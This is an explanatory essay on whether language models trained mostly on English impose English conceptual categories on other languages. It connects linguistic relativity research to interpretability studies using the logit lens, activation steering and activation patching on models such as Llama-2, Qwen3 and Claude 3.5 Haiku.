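# Do language models trained mostly on English impose English categories on other languages?

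## What linguistic relativity claims and what a latent space is

Speakers of Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, use the words for "in front of" and "behind" differently from English speakers. When two balls lie on the floor in a line leading away from the speaker, an English speaker says that the farther ball is behind the nearer one. A Hausa speaker, as Caron explained in *From body to space and time* (1998), would rather say that the farther ball is in front of the nearer one. English speakers treat the nearer ball as if it faced them, so its front is the side towards them, whereas Hausa speakers treat it as if it faced the same way as they do, so its front is the far side.

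A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. When somebody asks it in Hausa which ball is in front, it has to follow either the Hausa convention or the English one. Most such models have learned mainly from English, so a model may well answer as an English speaker would. That would be imposition, which means that a model working in another language draws a distinction as English does where native speakers draw it differently. The suspicion that models do this comes from a much older argument about people.

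### Linguistic relativity

Linguistic relativity is the claim that the language people speak influences how they attend, remember, categorise or reason. Wilhelm von Humboldt proposed a version of it in the early nineteenth century, but its best-known advocate is Benjamin Lee Whorf, a student of the linguist Edward Sapir. "We dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages," Whorf wrote in *Science and Linguistics* (1940). He argued that two observers with the same physical evidence will not arrive at the same picture of the universe unless their languages are similar or "can in some way be calibrated". One of his examples came from Hopi, a language of Arizona, in which the words for lightning, wave and flame are verbs because they name brief events. English uses nouns for all three, as it does for "house".

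Whorf presented this as something linguists had discovered, and he proposed no test of it. The linguist Harry Hoijer coined the label "Sapir–Whorf hypothesis" in a 1954 paper, after both men had died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* points out that Hoijer's paper never clearly states the hypothesis.

The strongest version of linguistic relativity is linguistic determinism, the claim that language fixes what its speakers can think. Scholars disagree about whether Whorf held it. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic relativity*, read him as a determinist, and he did call the terms of a language's classification "absolutely obligatory". But in the same essay Whorf allowed that a linguist familiar with many very different languages would come closest to escaping the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with determinism. Researchers have since largely rejected determinism,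 which requires a tight link between language and thought and a loose one between thought and the world. Wolff and Holmes review evidence for the opposite pattern, in which speakers of different languages diverge in how they name things but agree much more closely about which things are alike.

Weaker versions survive, though "language has some influence on thought" is too vague for any experiment to contradict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a testable version that combines a linguistic claim with a psychological one. The linguistic claim is that some feature is obligatory in one language and optional in another. The psychological claim is that habitually using the language that requires the feature is associated with a particular effect on cognition outside language. Obligation matters because speakers who can leave out a distinction need not attend to it. Spanish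 speakers, for example, must choose between an intimate and a formal "you", so they might be more alert than English speakers to how formal a relationship is. That conjecture could be false even if the description of the grammar is correct.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most linguists leaned towards universalism. Noam Chomsky argued that all languages share one underlying structure. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that the number of basic colour words in a language predicts which ones they are. In their account, every language has words for dark and light, a third word is red, and a fourth is yellow or green. This common order suggested that languages reflect human perception more than they shape it, but the remaining differences in naming could still affect speakers.

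Experiments on narrower claims began to revive linguistic relativity in the late 1980s, although Wolff and Holmes recall that it was still "all but given up for dead" in the early 1990s. By 2010 they described a family of proposals that cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. Some propose that words may come to mind unprompted during a task and speed it up or interfere with it. Others propose that words may supply a tool, as number words do for exact counting, or leave habits of attention that persist when people are not speaking.

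The most modest version of linguistic relativity limits language's influence on thought to the act of using language. Slobin (1987) named this version in *Thinking for speaking*. It proposes that speakers attend to what their language requires them to express, mainly while they prepare to speak, and that the proposed effect fades soon after they stop talking. In Slobin's later wording, which Brown and Levinson quote in *Language as Mind Tools* (2009), a speaker "fits one's thoughts into available linguistic frames". For example, English speakers must attend to when an event happened because English verbs carry tense, which Mandarin verbs do not require.

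Researchers still dispute how much further the influence goes. Casasanto (2016), in *Linguistic Relativity*, notes that some of the most thoroughly studied effects disappear when participants do a second, verbal task at the same time. Some researchers have concluded that relativity is limited to "thinking for speaking", the thinking people do to put something into words, aloud or silently. Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), in *Relations between language and thought*, hold that language affects ongoing mental processing but does not change the underlying concepts. In 2025, *Conceptualisation of event roles in L1 and L2 by Japanese learners* still found no consensus, but it did find growing support for the idea that language makes certain kinds of thinking easier.

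### From text to vectors and back

Whether a model could carry English distinctions into Hausa depends on how it turns a question into an answer. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe the processing steps in Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023.

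A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama-2's list has 32,000 entries. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. At this point, a token has the same vector in every sentence.

The vectors next pass through the layers, of which the smallest model has 32 and the largest 80. A layer does not replace a vector. It computes a correction and adds it:

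hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + fⱼ(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the vector of the i-th token after layer j, and fⱼ is the computation layer j performs. The brackets run from the first token to the i-th, so each correction can depend on all the earlier text but not on later text. The vector for "front" can therefore reflect that the preceding words were about two balls and a person looking at them.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a second large table, the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each of the 32,000 tokens. A function called softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program selects a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

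A language model's latent space is the space of vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent text between the model's input and output. Each vector is a point, and researchers can measure the distance between two points. The points have no built-in labels marking them as English or Hausa. Because a vector has the same number of entries at every layer, researchers can also convert one from a middle layer into word predictions as if it came from the last layer, a method called the logit lens.

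Languages come to share part of this space, mostly in the middle layers, where equivalent words of different languages get similar vectors. The most likely reason is that a model has a limited set of adjustable numbers, and storing what a ball is once uses fewer of them than storing it again for every language. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked this in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, at successive stages of its training. For each concept, the study identified the neurons (the individual units of a layer) that were most specialized for that concept in each language, then calculated what proportion of them two languages had in common. There was no strong overlap in the early layers, even where languages share pieces of words. Overlap was substantial in layers 10 to 17, especially late in training, and fell again in the final layers, where the model has to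 produce the words of one particular language.

This sharing does not seem to depend on how much translated text a model is trained on. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) tested this by training models on Finnish and English with different amounts of text that paired sentences with their translations. After about 200 billion tokens, the general level of alignment between the two languages was the same whatever the amount. The neurons most specific to one language were in the first and last few layers, with few or none in the middle.

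Languages contribute to the shared space very unequally. English made up 89.70 per cent of Llama-2's training text, and the imbalance persists in later models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the language mix for widely used models with downloadable weights by having them generate text without a prompt and counting the languages in the output. The share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. If one region of the space represents "in front of" in every language, English text probably had the most influence on where that region lies. This makes it plausible that a model imposes English categories on other languages, though it could still learn a separate Hausa convention and apply it in its later layers.

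### Imposition, degradation and variation

A model can answer differently in two languages without being wrong. Tamil has two words for "we", one that includes the person addressed and one that excludes them, and its speakers must choose between them. A model that chooses correctly in Tamil and writes plain "we" in English does what speakers of both languages do. Such variation between languages is common. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and found closer correspondence for social and cultural meanings than for those concerning nature and motion. They measured these relations using word vectors from two multilingual models, so if English had made those vectors more similar across languages, the languages would look more alike than they are.

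Degradation means that a model does worse in another language without its errors following the English pattern. For example, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* reports scores about 10 points lower in Russian than in English on a set of school mathematics problems. The problems have the same answers in both languages, so there is no English category for the model to import, and the lower scores point to weaker command of Russian or weaker reasoning in it.

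If a model imposes English categories on another language, its errors lean toward English. In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models that take images as well as text and reported that English "tends to dominate other languages", including some, such as Hausa and Tamil, that have their own conventions for front and back. To support such a finding, researchers have to know how English speakers and native speakers of the other language each draw the distinction, and then check whose usage the model's answers follow. A low score alone is not enough, because when a question has only two possible answers, a model that guesses in Hausa will agree with English about half the time.

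### Where the comparison with people is weak

Linguistic relativity concerns how Hausa affects the people who speak it, whereas imposition concerns how English affects what a model writes in Hausa. Imposition is closer to a learner carrying habits from a first language into a second. We can therefore conclude little about models from evidence that language does or does not influence human thought, and three other differences make the comparison weaker still.

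People can rely on perception as well as language. Wolff and Holmes cite research showing that infants and non-human primates are capable of fairly sophisticated thinking without language, and they point to the close tie between adults' concepts and the world. A model has no perception apart from its data. If it learns from text alone, all its information about balls and floors comes from what people wrote about them. Models that also learn from images have a little more information, but much of their image data is already paired with words.

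Moreover, every category in text is already expressed in words. A child in a Hausa-speaking family sees many arrangements of objects that nobody describes, but a model receives a description of two balls only after its author has chosen "in front" or "behind". The grounds on which psychologists rejected determinism for people are therefore largely missing for models, and something near determinism could hold for a model even though it fails for humans. Thinking for speaking is also harder to isolate in models. Experimenters can ask a person to watch a scene without describing it, whereas a language model's whole computation leads up to the next token.

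Models also learn many languages at once, in a single set of weights, so bilinguals are a closer human parallel than the separate groups of speakers that many of the human experiments compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry cites work in which the influence of grammatical gender on bilinguals varied with the language they were using. A model might likewise switch conventions with the language of the question. But Chinese made up only 0.13 per cent of Llama-2's training text, and hardly any bilingual has had such unequal exposure to their languages.

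### Three views of where English enters

One view is that English shapes the shared space itself. Wendler and colleagues argue that in Llama-2, the region where the model handles concepts lies closer to English than to other languages. A rival view is that the shared space belongs to no language, and that the English words researchers find in the middle layers are a by-product of how they read those layers. A third view is that English enters mainly through the text: training material translated from English, tokenisers that cut other languages into more pieces, and the phrasing of questions.

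## The view that models work in a space shaped by English

Supporters of this view point out that Llama-2's training text held about 690 English tokens for every Chinese one, so the model probably formed nearly all its concepts from English. The easiest way for it to handle Chinese is then to attach Chinese words to those concepts. People sometimes translate a question into English before giving it to a model, and the answers often improve. Wendler and colleagues asked whether models make a similar detour internally, without being instructed to. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) reached the strongest conclusion, that models choose the important words of a sentence in a space close to English even when both the question and the answer are in another language.

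Wendler and colleagues argue that if a model's concepts lean towards English, English could affect its emotional stance or its reasoning about time, as well as its grammar and choice of words. They base this partly on research on linguistic relativity, citing psychological work on how a concept's emotional value can differ between languages and a study of Aymara, an Andean language whose speakers talk of the future as behind them.

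### Reading the middle layers as words

The main evidence comes from the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final step, from vector to word probabilities, to a vector from an earlier layer:

P(next token = t | hₙ⁽ʲ⁾) = softmax(U hₙ⁽ʲ⁾)ₜ = exp(uₜ · hₙ⁽ʲ⁾) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · hₙ⁽ʲ⁾)

Here hₙ⁽ʲ⁾ is the vector of the prompt's last token after layer j. U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row, uₜ, for each token t in the vocabulary. A token's score is high when hₙ⁽ʲ⁾ points in a similar direction to that token's row. The sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

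Wendler and colleagues illustrate the method with a translation from French into Chinese. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese equivalents, then gives the French word "fleur" (flower), the Chinese name for the Chinese language and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be 花, the Chinese for "flower". To see what the model has computed by layer 20, for example, a researcher takes the vector of the quotation mark after that layer, multiplies it by U, applies softmax and finds the most probable token. In the smallest Llama-2 model, 花 is the most probable token at the last layer. In earlier layers, the most probable token is the English word "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

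Because of the exponential, a modest difference in score becomes a large difference in probability. If the score of "flower" is 3 points higher than that of 花, "flower" is about 20 times as probable. The lens can therefore show English dominating a layer when the vector is only slightly closer to the English word.

### The three phases in Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues ran this analysis on all three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They needed words that clearly belonged to one language, so they searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, and found 139. They also tested German, French and Russian, leaving out any word that began with the same token as its English equivalent.

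The models did three tasks. The first was translation, as with "fleur". The second was repetition, in which the model had to copy a word in the same language. The third was a cloze task, in which the model had to supply a missing word, such as the name of something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift.

The results for translation and cloze were similar at every model size. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply in the last five layers.

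Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model into three phases. Through layer 40, the lens shows probability spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, probability concentrates on a few tokens, and English is the most probable language. From layer 71 onwards, Chinese is the most probable.

Wendler and colleagues reject the obvious reading, that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Their evidence is a measurement of how closely each vector lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, compared with how closely those rows line up with one another. The figure stayed at around 20 per cent until layer 70 and then rose to 30 per cent. Most of what a middle-layer vector contains therefore has no bearing on the next word, which is hard to reconcile with the model first settling on "flower" and then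 translating it.

They propose instead that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. English is then a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". This claim is weaker than saying that the model translates into English, but it matters more to whether the model imposes English categories. A model that only passed through English words might still keep a Chinese concept intact in the rest of the vector, whereas a concept drawn closer to English is already altered.

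### Whole sentences and steering

Single words in a rigid format are a narrow test. Schut and colleagues let four newer models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and applied the logit lens to each word as it appeared. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English words appeared in this way before the small words "du" and "le".

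The researchers found the same division when they collected 720 sentences from each model and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the layers. The equivalents of nouns and verbs often had. In Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, the equivalents of conjunctions, determiners (words such as "the") and adpositions (words such as "in" and "behind") seldom had.

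The share of Mandarin words with an English forerunner ranged from 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B to 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four models. Variety in the training text explains only part of this difference. Mixtral-8x22B showed more English than Llama-3.1-70B even in French and German, which both models had learned. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less room for separate representations.

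These results differ between kinds of word, which limits what they imply for linguistic relativity. Many of the distinctions that relativity researchers study are grammatical, and "in front of" and "behind" belong to the group that seldom passed through English in two of the models. But the lens may not detect English influence on such words. French "du", for example, combines "of" and "the", so it has no single English equivalent for the lens to detect.

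Schut and colleagues also tested whether the English found in the middle layers affects what a model writes, using activation steering. To push a model towards the topic of love, for instance, a researcher subtracts the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" and adds the result, v, to the model's internal state at some layer:

h ← h + γv

The number γ sets how strongly the vector steers the model. The team prepared 72 target words, each with ten example sentences and ten unfinished prompts in every language. A trial succeeded if the model used the target word without stuttering or producing nonsense. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors computed from sentences in the language the model was writing. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were not tied to any language, vectors from every language should steer about equally well.

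This is better evidence than the lens alone, because it involves changing the model and observing the result. But the English vectors may have worked best only because they were more accurate. A steering vector is estimated from a few sentences, and a model that knows English best will probably represent English sentences with the least noise. The English vector could then be the best estimate of a direction that is itself neutral between languages. Both explanations fit another finding by Schut and colleagues, that vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, though each had a component specific to its language.

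### Models that learned other languages

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, training on a different mix of languages should change the result. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size on Japanese tasks. Many Japanese words need several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens to get the probability of the whole word.

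| Model | Training text | Language the lens finds in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2 trillion tokens, 89.70% English and 0.10% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's text, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

Japanese made up only about 4 per cent of the text across both stages of Swallow's training, yet it appeared clearly in the middle layers. This suggests that text used later in training has more influence than its share of the total would imply. In LLM-jp, English almost vanished from the middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

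Researchers call the language that the lens finds in the middle layers the model's latent language. LLM-jp's latent language also depended on the language of the answer. Japanese words were more probable than English words when the model had to produce Chinese, but less probable when it had to produce French. The lens found whichever of the two main training languages was more similar to the language of the answer.

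The pattern extends beyond Japanese. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. Most of those that began as English models and were trained further still relied mainly on English, whereas those trained on a balanced mix from the start relied mainly on their own specialised language. The exception was Lucie-7B, a French model in which English words sometimes dominated. The researchers attributed this to the many words that English and French share. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared two models on Chinese cloze questions at successive points in their training. English dominated in both around layer 24, but it was generally less probable in the model with the more multilingual training.

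*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) fits this view less well. It broke the models' internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. As the share of English in the training text rose, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77 to 84 per cent, as the view predicts. But the other languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89 per cent, so they were not all grouped around English.

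### Newer models

The logit lens requires a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on closed commercial models. Among recent models with downloadable weights, some still have an English phase and others do not. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese and identified the language of the words that the lens returned at each layer. In Qwen3-32B, a Chinese company's model, English dominated until about layer 55, whatever the question's language. In BLOOM-7.1B, a smaller, older model with a more multilingual design, the probability of English stayed below 10 per cent. BLOOM also failed at most of the tasks, so it does not show that a capable model can work without an English phase. LLM-jp comes closer to showing this.

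Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the last two layers of Qwen3-32B. On exam questions in one language with instructions in English, the share of answers in the intended language rose from about 8 per cent to over 99 per cent, while the middle layers hardly changed. A model can therefore write consistently in Hindi or Arabic while the lens still shows English in its middle layers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an English-centred pathway in models built for step-by-step reasoning.

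Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the choice of language from the content of a sentence. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied one internal vector from the good run into the bad one, a technique called activation patching. When the good run was a translation into English, copying the vector at layer 16 of Gemma 3's 34 layers made most of the bad runs come out in English. A vector from an unrelated sentence or an average over many sentences worked just as well. A vector from the same sentence gave a better translation than one from another sentence only from layer 17 onward. The choice between two closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, was not settled until about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the models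 adopt English as a default before they settle on content and later replace it if another language is needed.

The vectors came from runs that were already translating into English, so they would be expected to carry English with them. The evidence for an English default is how early they take effect. But the result is a problem for the view that concepts themselves lean towards English, because whatever switched the output to English at layer 16 had nothing to do with the meaning of the particular sentence. When the lens shows "flower" in a middle layer, the cause may be a general signal to write English, and the concept of a flower may be no more English than Chinese.

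### What closeness to an English word can mean

The lens can return only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so when a vector represents something that no single token expresses, the lens returns the nearest token. This puts languages with few tokens of their own at a disadvantage. When Zhong and colleagues had Llama-2 translate the French "préparation" into Chinese, the lens returned the English fragment "prepar" from the middle layers. The first character of the Chinese answer, 准, has no token of its own in Llama-2, so the model builds it from bytes, the first of which means nothing by itself. Llama-2 has no Chinese token with the meaning of "prepar" that the lens could return instead.

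Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing single-token Chinese words, but word frequency could still have affected their results. Suppose that the rows for "flower" and 花 each consist of a shared part, c, for the concept, plus a remainder for everything else, which is e for the English word and z for the Chinese one. The difference between their scores is then

(c + e) · h − (c + z) · h = (e − z) · h

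The concept no longer appears in the comparison. "Flower" can score higher than 花 even if the two words express the same concept and h represents that concept neutrally, as long as h lines up better with e than with z.

Word frequency is plausibly part of those remainders. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that two older models, BERT and GPT-2, use a specific direction in the space that holds the output tokens to encode how common a word is, and that one set of parameters near the output raises the probability of common words. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that words of similar frequency cluster in a multilingual version of BERT. These results may not hold for Llama-2, which has a different design. But its training data has 690 English tokens for every Chinese one, so "flower" is bound to be far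 more common there than 花.

The experiments on training mix cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same results. Japanese words are common in LLM-jp's training text, so frequency alone would make them prominent, whether or not the concepts had become more Japanese. The results of Schut and colleagues are more informative. If only frequency mattered, "the" and "of", which are among the most common words in English, should appear in the middle layers more often than "lake" or "sun", but in two of the models they appeared less often. Frequency may well exaggerate the lead of English, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

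Researchers can also check the logit lens by comparing it with other methods. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the logit lens and two other methods to the same vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. One was the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer that brings its vectors closer to the form used in the last layer. The other recorded where the vectors for text in each language usually lie and calculated which language's region a new vector falls in, without converting the vectors into words.

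The ordinary lens found much more English than the other two methods. The gap was wide in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still showed strong English in the third quarter of the layers while the region-based method already favoured the language of the task. When Bayazit and colleagues followed two models through training, the word-based and region-based methods rarely identified the same leading language at any stage.

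Each alternative to the ordinary lens has its own bias, so the ordinary lens is not necessarily wrong. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so for a Chinese answer it tends to turn an English intermediate state into Chinese, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The regions come from vectors for text in each language, so a vector that still carries traces of a Turkish prompt tends to count as Turkish. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot independently tell which method is right. Their results show that the strength of the English phase depends partly on the method used to measure it. But when they measured three models with the same lens, Llama-2 had more English in its middle layers than the more multilingual Aya-23 and Apertus.

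### From English words to English categories

A model whose middle-layer vectors lie close to English words may still not draw the same distinctions as English. To find the boundary of a category, researchers have to compare cases on either side of it. The vector for "fleur" lies near "flower", but French, Chinese and English speakers largely agree about what counts as a flower. Wendler and colleagues chose words with clear one-to-one translations because they needed to identify the language, and such words are the least likely to reveal a difference in categories.

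The inference could go wrong because the logit lens can give the same reading whether or not a model imposes an English category. Suppose a model has to say in Hausa where the farther of the two balls on the floor is, and its middle layers favour the English word "behind". Its last layers might convert this into the Hausa word for "behind", which would impose the English category, or they might produce the Hausa word for "in front of", which is how a Hausa speaker would describe the scene.

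English-leaning middle layers affect a model's answers to some questions about culture but not others. When Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year begins, the middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, but later layers arrived at the correct answer, April. In later work, they asked an English-centred model, also in Japanese, for the longest river in "our country". Its middle layers favoured the Mississippi, and its final answer was still wrong for Japan. These mistakes are about which country is meant, not about the category "river", which Japanese and English speakers share.

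The latent language also predicts a model's performance poorly. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tried to disturb three models' latent language by adding long passages in English, Japanese or Chinese to questions about geography and culture. The hypothesis was that accuracy would fall as the latent language became less consistent. For LLM-jp-3, accuracy and consistency fell together almost perfectly on English questions with added English text. For Gemma 3, however, accuracy on English questions was highest where the latent language was least consistent.

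A test of categories has to use words whose meanings differ between languages. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) started with the 100 English words that have the most meanings in a standard lexical database. English "tie", for example, can mean a necktie, a fastening or a drawn game, whereas French "cravate" means a necktie. They had a model translate the words into nine languages, then asked 16 models for five meanings of each translated word, with example sentences. One model wrote in French that trees were tied together with "cravates", as if the word could also mean a fastening, as "tie" can.

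A judging model compared the answers with dictionaries of each language. It rejected 20 per cent of the meanings given by the best model and 41 per cent of those given by the worst. English dictionaries supported about 70 per cent of the rejected meanings, an error to be expected if models impose English categories. But the figure is probably too high. The researchers chose words with unusually many English meanings, so even a random wrong guess had a fair chance of matching one of them. Asking for exactly five meanings also pushes a model to invent some when a word has only two or three, and the judging model agreed with native speakers only about 77 per cent of the time.

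Badanin and colleagues suggest that "cravate" takes on the meanings of "tie" because the two words lie close together in latent space. But their benchmark measures only what models write, and a model could also learn this mistake from French text badly translated from English.

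## The view that the shared space belongs to no single language

Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. Supporters of a rival view agree that the middle layers hold concepts but deny that the concepts are English. On this view, a model forms one representation of each concept because all its languages describe the same world, and the logit lens returns English words only because they are the easiest for it to decode. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) argues more generally that languages differ in form but share an underlying meaning that reflects a common reality. It acknowledges that its own multilingual analyses leaned towards Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Russian and Hindi. If this rival view is right, a model can answer in Hausa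 without relying on an English concept of "behind".

### A hub for meaning

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, borrowed the neuroscientific idea that one brain region integrates information from separate areas for sight, hearing and other senses. They proposed that a model's middle layers work similarly, giving inputs with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language. They found the same tendency for computer code, arithmetic, images and sounds.

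To test the idea on languages, they took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured how closely the vectors for the two sentences in each pair pointed in the same direction. Even unrelated sentences can have fairly similar vectors, so they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. The remaining similarity was greatest in the middle layers. This held for two models trained mainly on English, for the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2 and for BLOOM, which has no dominant language. In BLOOM's middle layers, the logit lens showed no leading language and mostly returned symbols without a clear meaning, yet translations still had similar vectors there.

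*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tested whether a shared space needs English at all. The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature f, they calculated what proportion of its activity, pₗ, came from text in each language l, and combined the proportions into one score:

H(f) = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ

A feature scores zero if it responds to only one language and highest if it responds equally to all of them. Scores rose towards the middle of the model's 12 layers and fell again at the end, as they did in models trained mostly on English, so a shared space forms without English.

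English may still determine the layout of the shared space when it dominates the training text. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that the dominant language anchors the space, because Llama-3's vectors for Chinese text lay closer to English words than to Chinese ones. But when they steered the model towards positive or negative continuations of Spanish and Chinese text, vectors made from the English words "good" and "bad" worked about as well as vectors made from Spanish or Chinese words. Schut and colleagues had found an advantage for English, but they were steering towards particular words, which may require a more accurate vector than a broad shift in sentiment does.

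### Changing the concept without changing the language

Activation patching, the technique Qian and Scherrer used, can show whether a model represents a concept separately from the output language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied it to word translation in the smallest Llama-2 model.

They used two prompts at a time, each beginning with five worked examples. In one pair, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The procedure has three steps:

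1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the vector of the last token after some layer j.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, but replace the vector of its last token after layer j with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and see which word becomes most probable.

In symbols, the replacement is

hₙ⁽ʲ⁾(target) ← hₙ⁽ʲ⁾(source)

where n stands for the last position in each prompt. The researchers repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts.

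| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | limone | Lemon | Italian |
| 17 to 31 | libro | Book | Italian |

In the middle range, the answer changed from Chinese to Italian but still meant "lemon". By layer 12 the last token's vector therefore carried the output language, but it didn't carry the concept until several layers later. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that models determine the language before the content. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the reverse.

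The remaining combination was the source concept in the target language, here "book" in Chinese. To produce it, the researchers copied the vectors of the word to be translated, instead of the vector of the last token, at layer j and every later layer. When they began at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", which meant they had changed the concept without changing the language.

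*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found that the choice of language takes up only a small part of a vector. Its prompts gave examples such as "water → eau" without naming the language, so the model had to infer which one to use. The researchers then copied vectors from these runs into runs whose examples pointed to a different language. Copying the whole vector produced the right word in the right language 52.6 per cent of the time. Copying just 92 of its 4,096 dimensions did so 29.6 per cent of the time, and copying the other 4,004 did so 0.7 per cent of the time.

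### Averaging a concept over several languages

These results still allow two explanations. The model might have one concept of a book and add the output language separately. Or it might have a German concept, a French concept and so on, with a learned route from each input language to each output language. Dumas and colleagues distinguished between them by averaging. If concept and language are independent, the vector for concept C in language ℓ is a sum of two parts, z_C + z_ℓ, and the average over k languages is

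(1/k) Σᵢ (z_C + z_ℓᵢ) = z_C + (1/k) Σᵢ z_ℓᵢ

Averaging leaves the concept part intact. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would mix those versions, and translation should get worse.

The researchers averaged each concept's vector over five prompts, with inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over several prompts in a single pair of languages did not raise it, so the benefit came from the variety of languages and not just from having more examples. Five other models also improved, including the more multilingual Aya-23. The models could also write a definition of a concept from its averaged vector, and these definitions were slightly better than those from a single language.

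The experiment is good evidence that a concept does not depend on the language of the prompt, but much weaker evidence that the concept is neutral between English and other languages. If Llama-2 attached German and Chinese words to a concept it had formed from English text, all five languages would lead to that concept, and averaging would work just as well. As with flowers, speakers of all these languages largely agree on what counts as a book or a lemon, so such words cannot show whether the concept is neutral or based on English.

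Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only very simple concepts. A harder case they suggest is the German word "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods. They also suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared space. If so, independence from the prompt's language does not guarantee neutrality.

### Shared circuits in Claude

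In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a larger commercial model, the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same groups of features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while other features indicated which language was in use.

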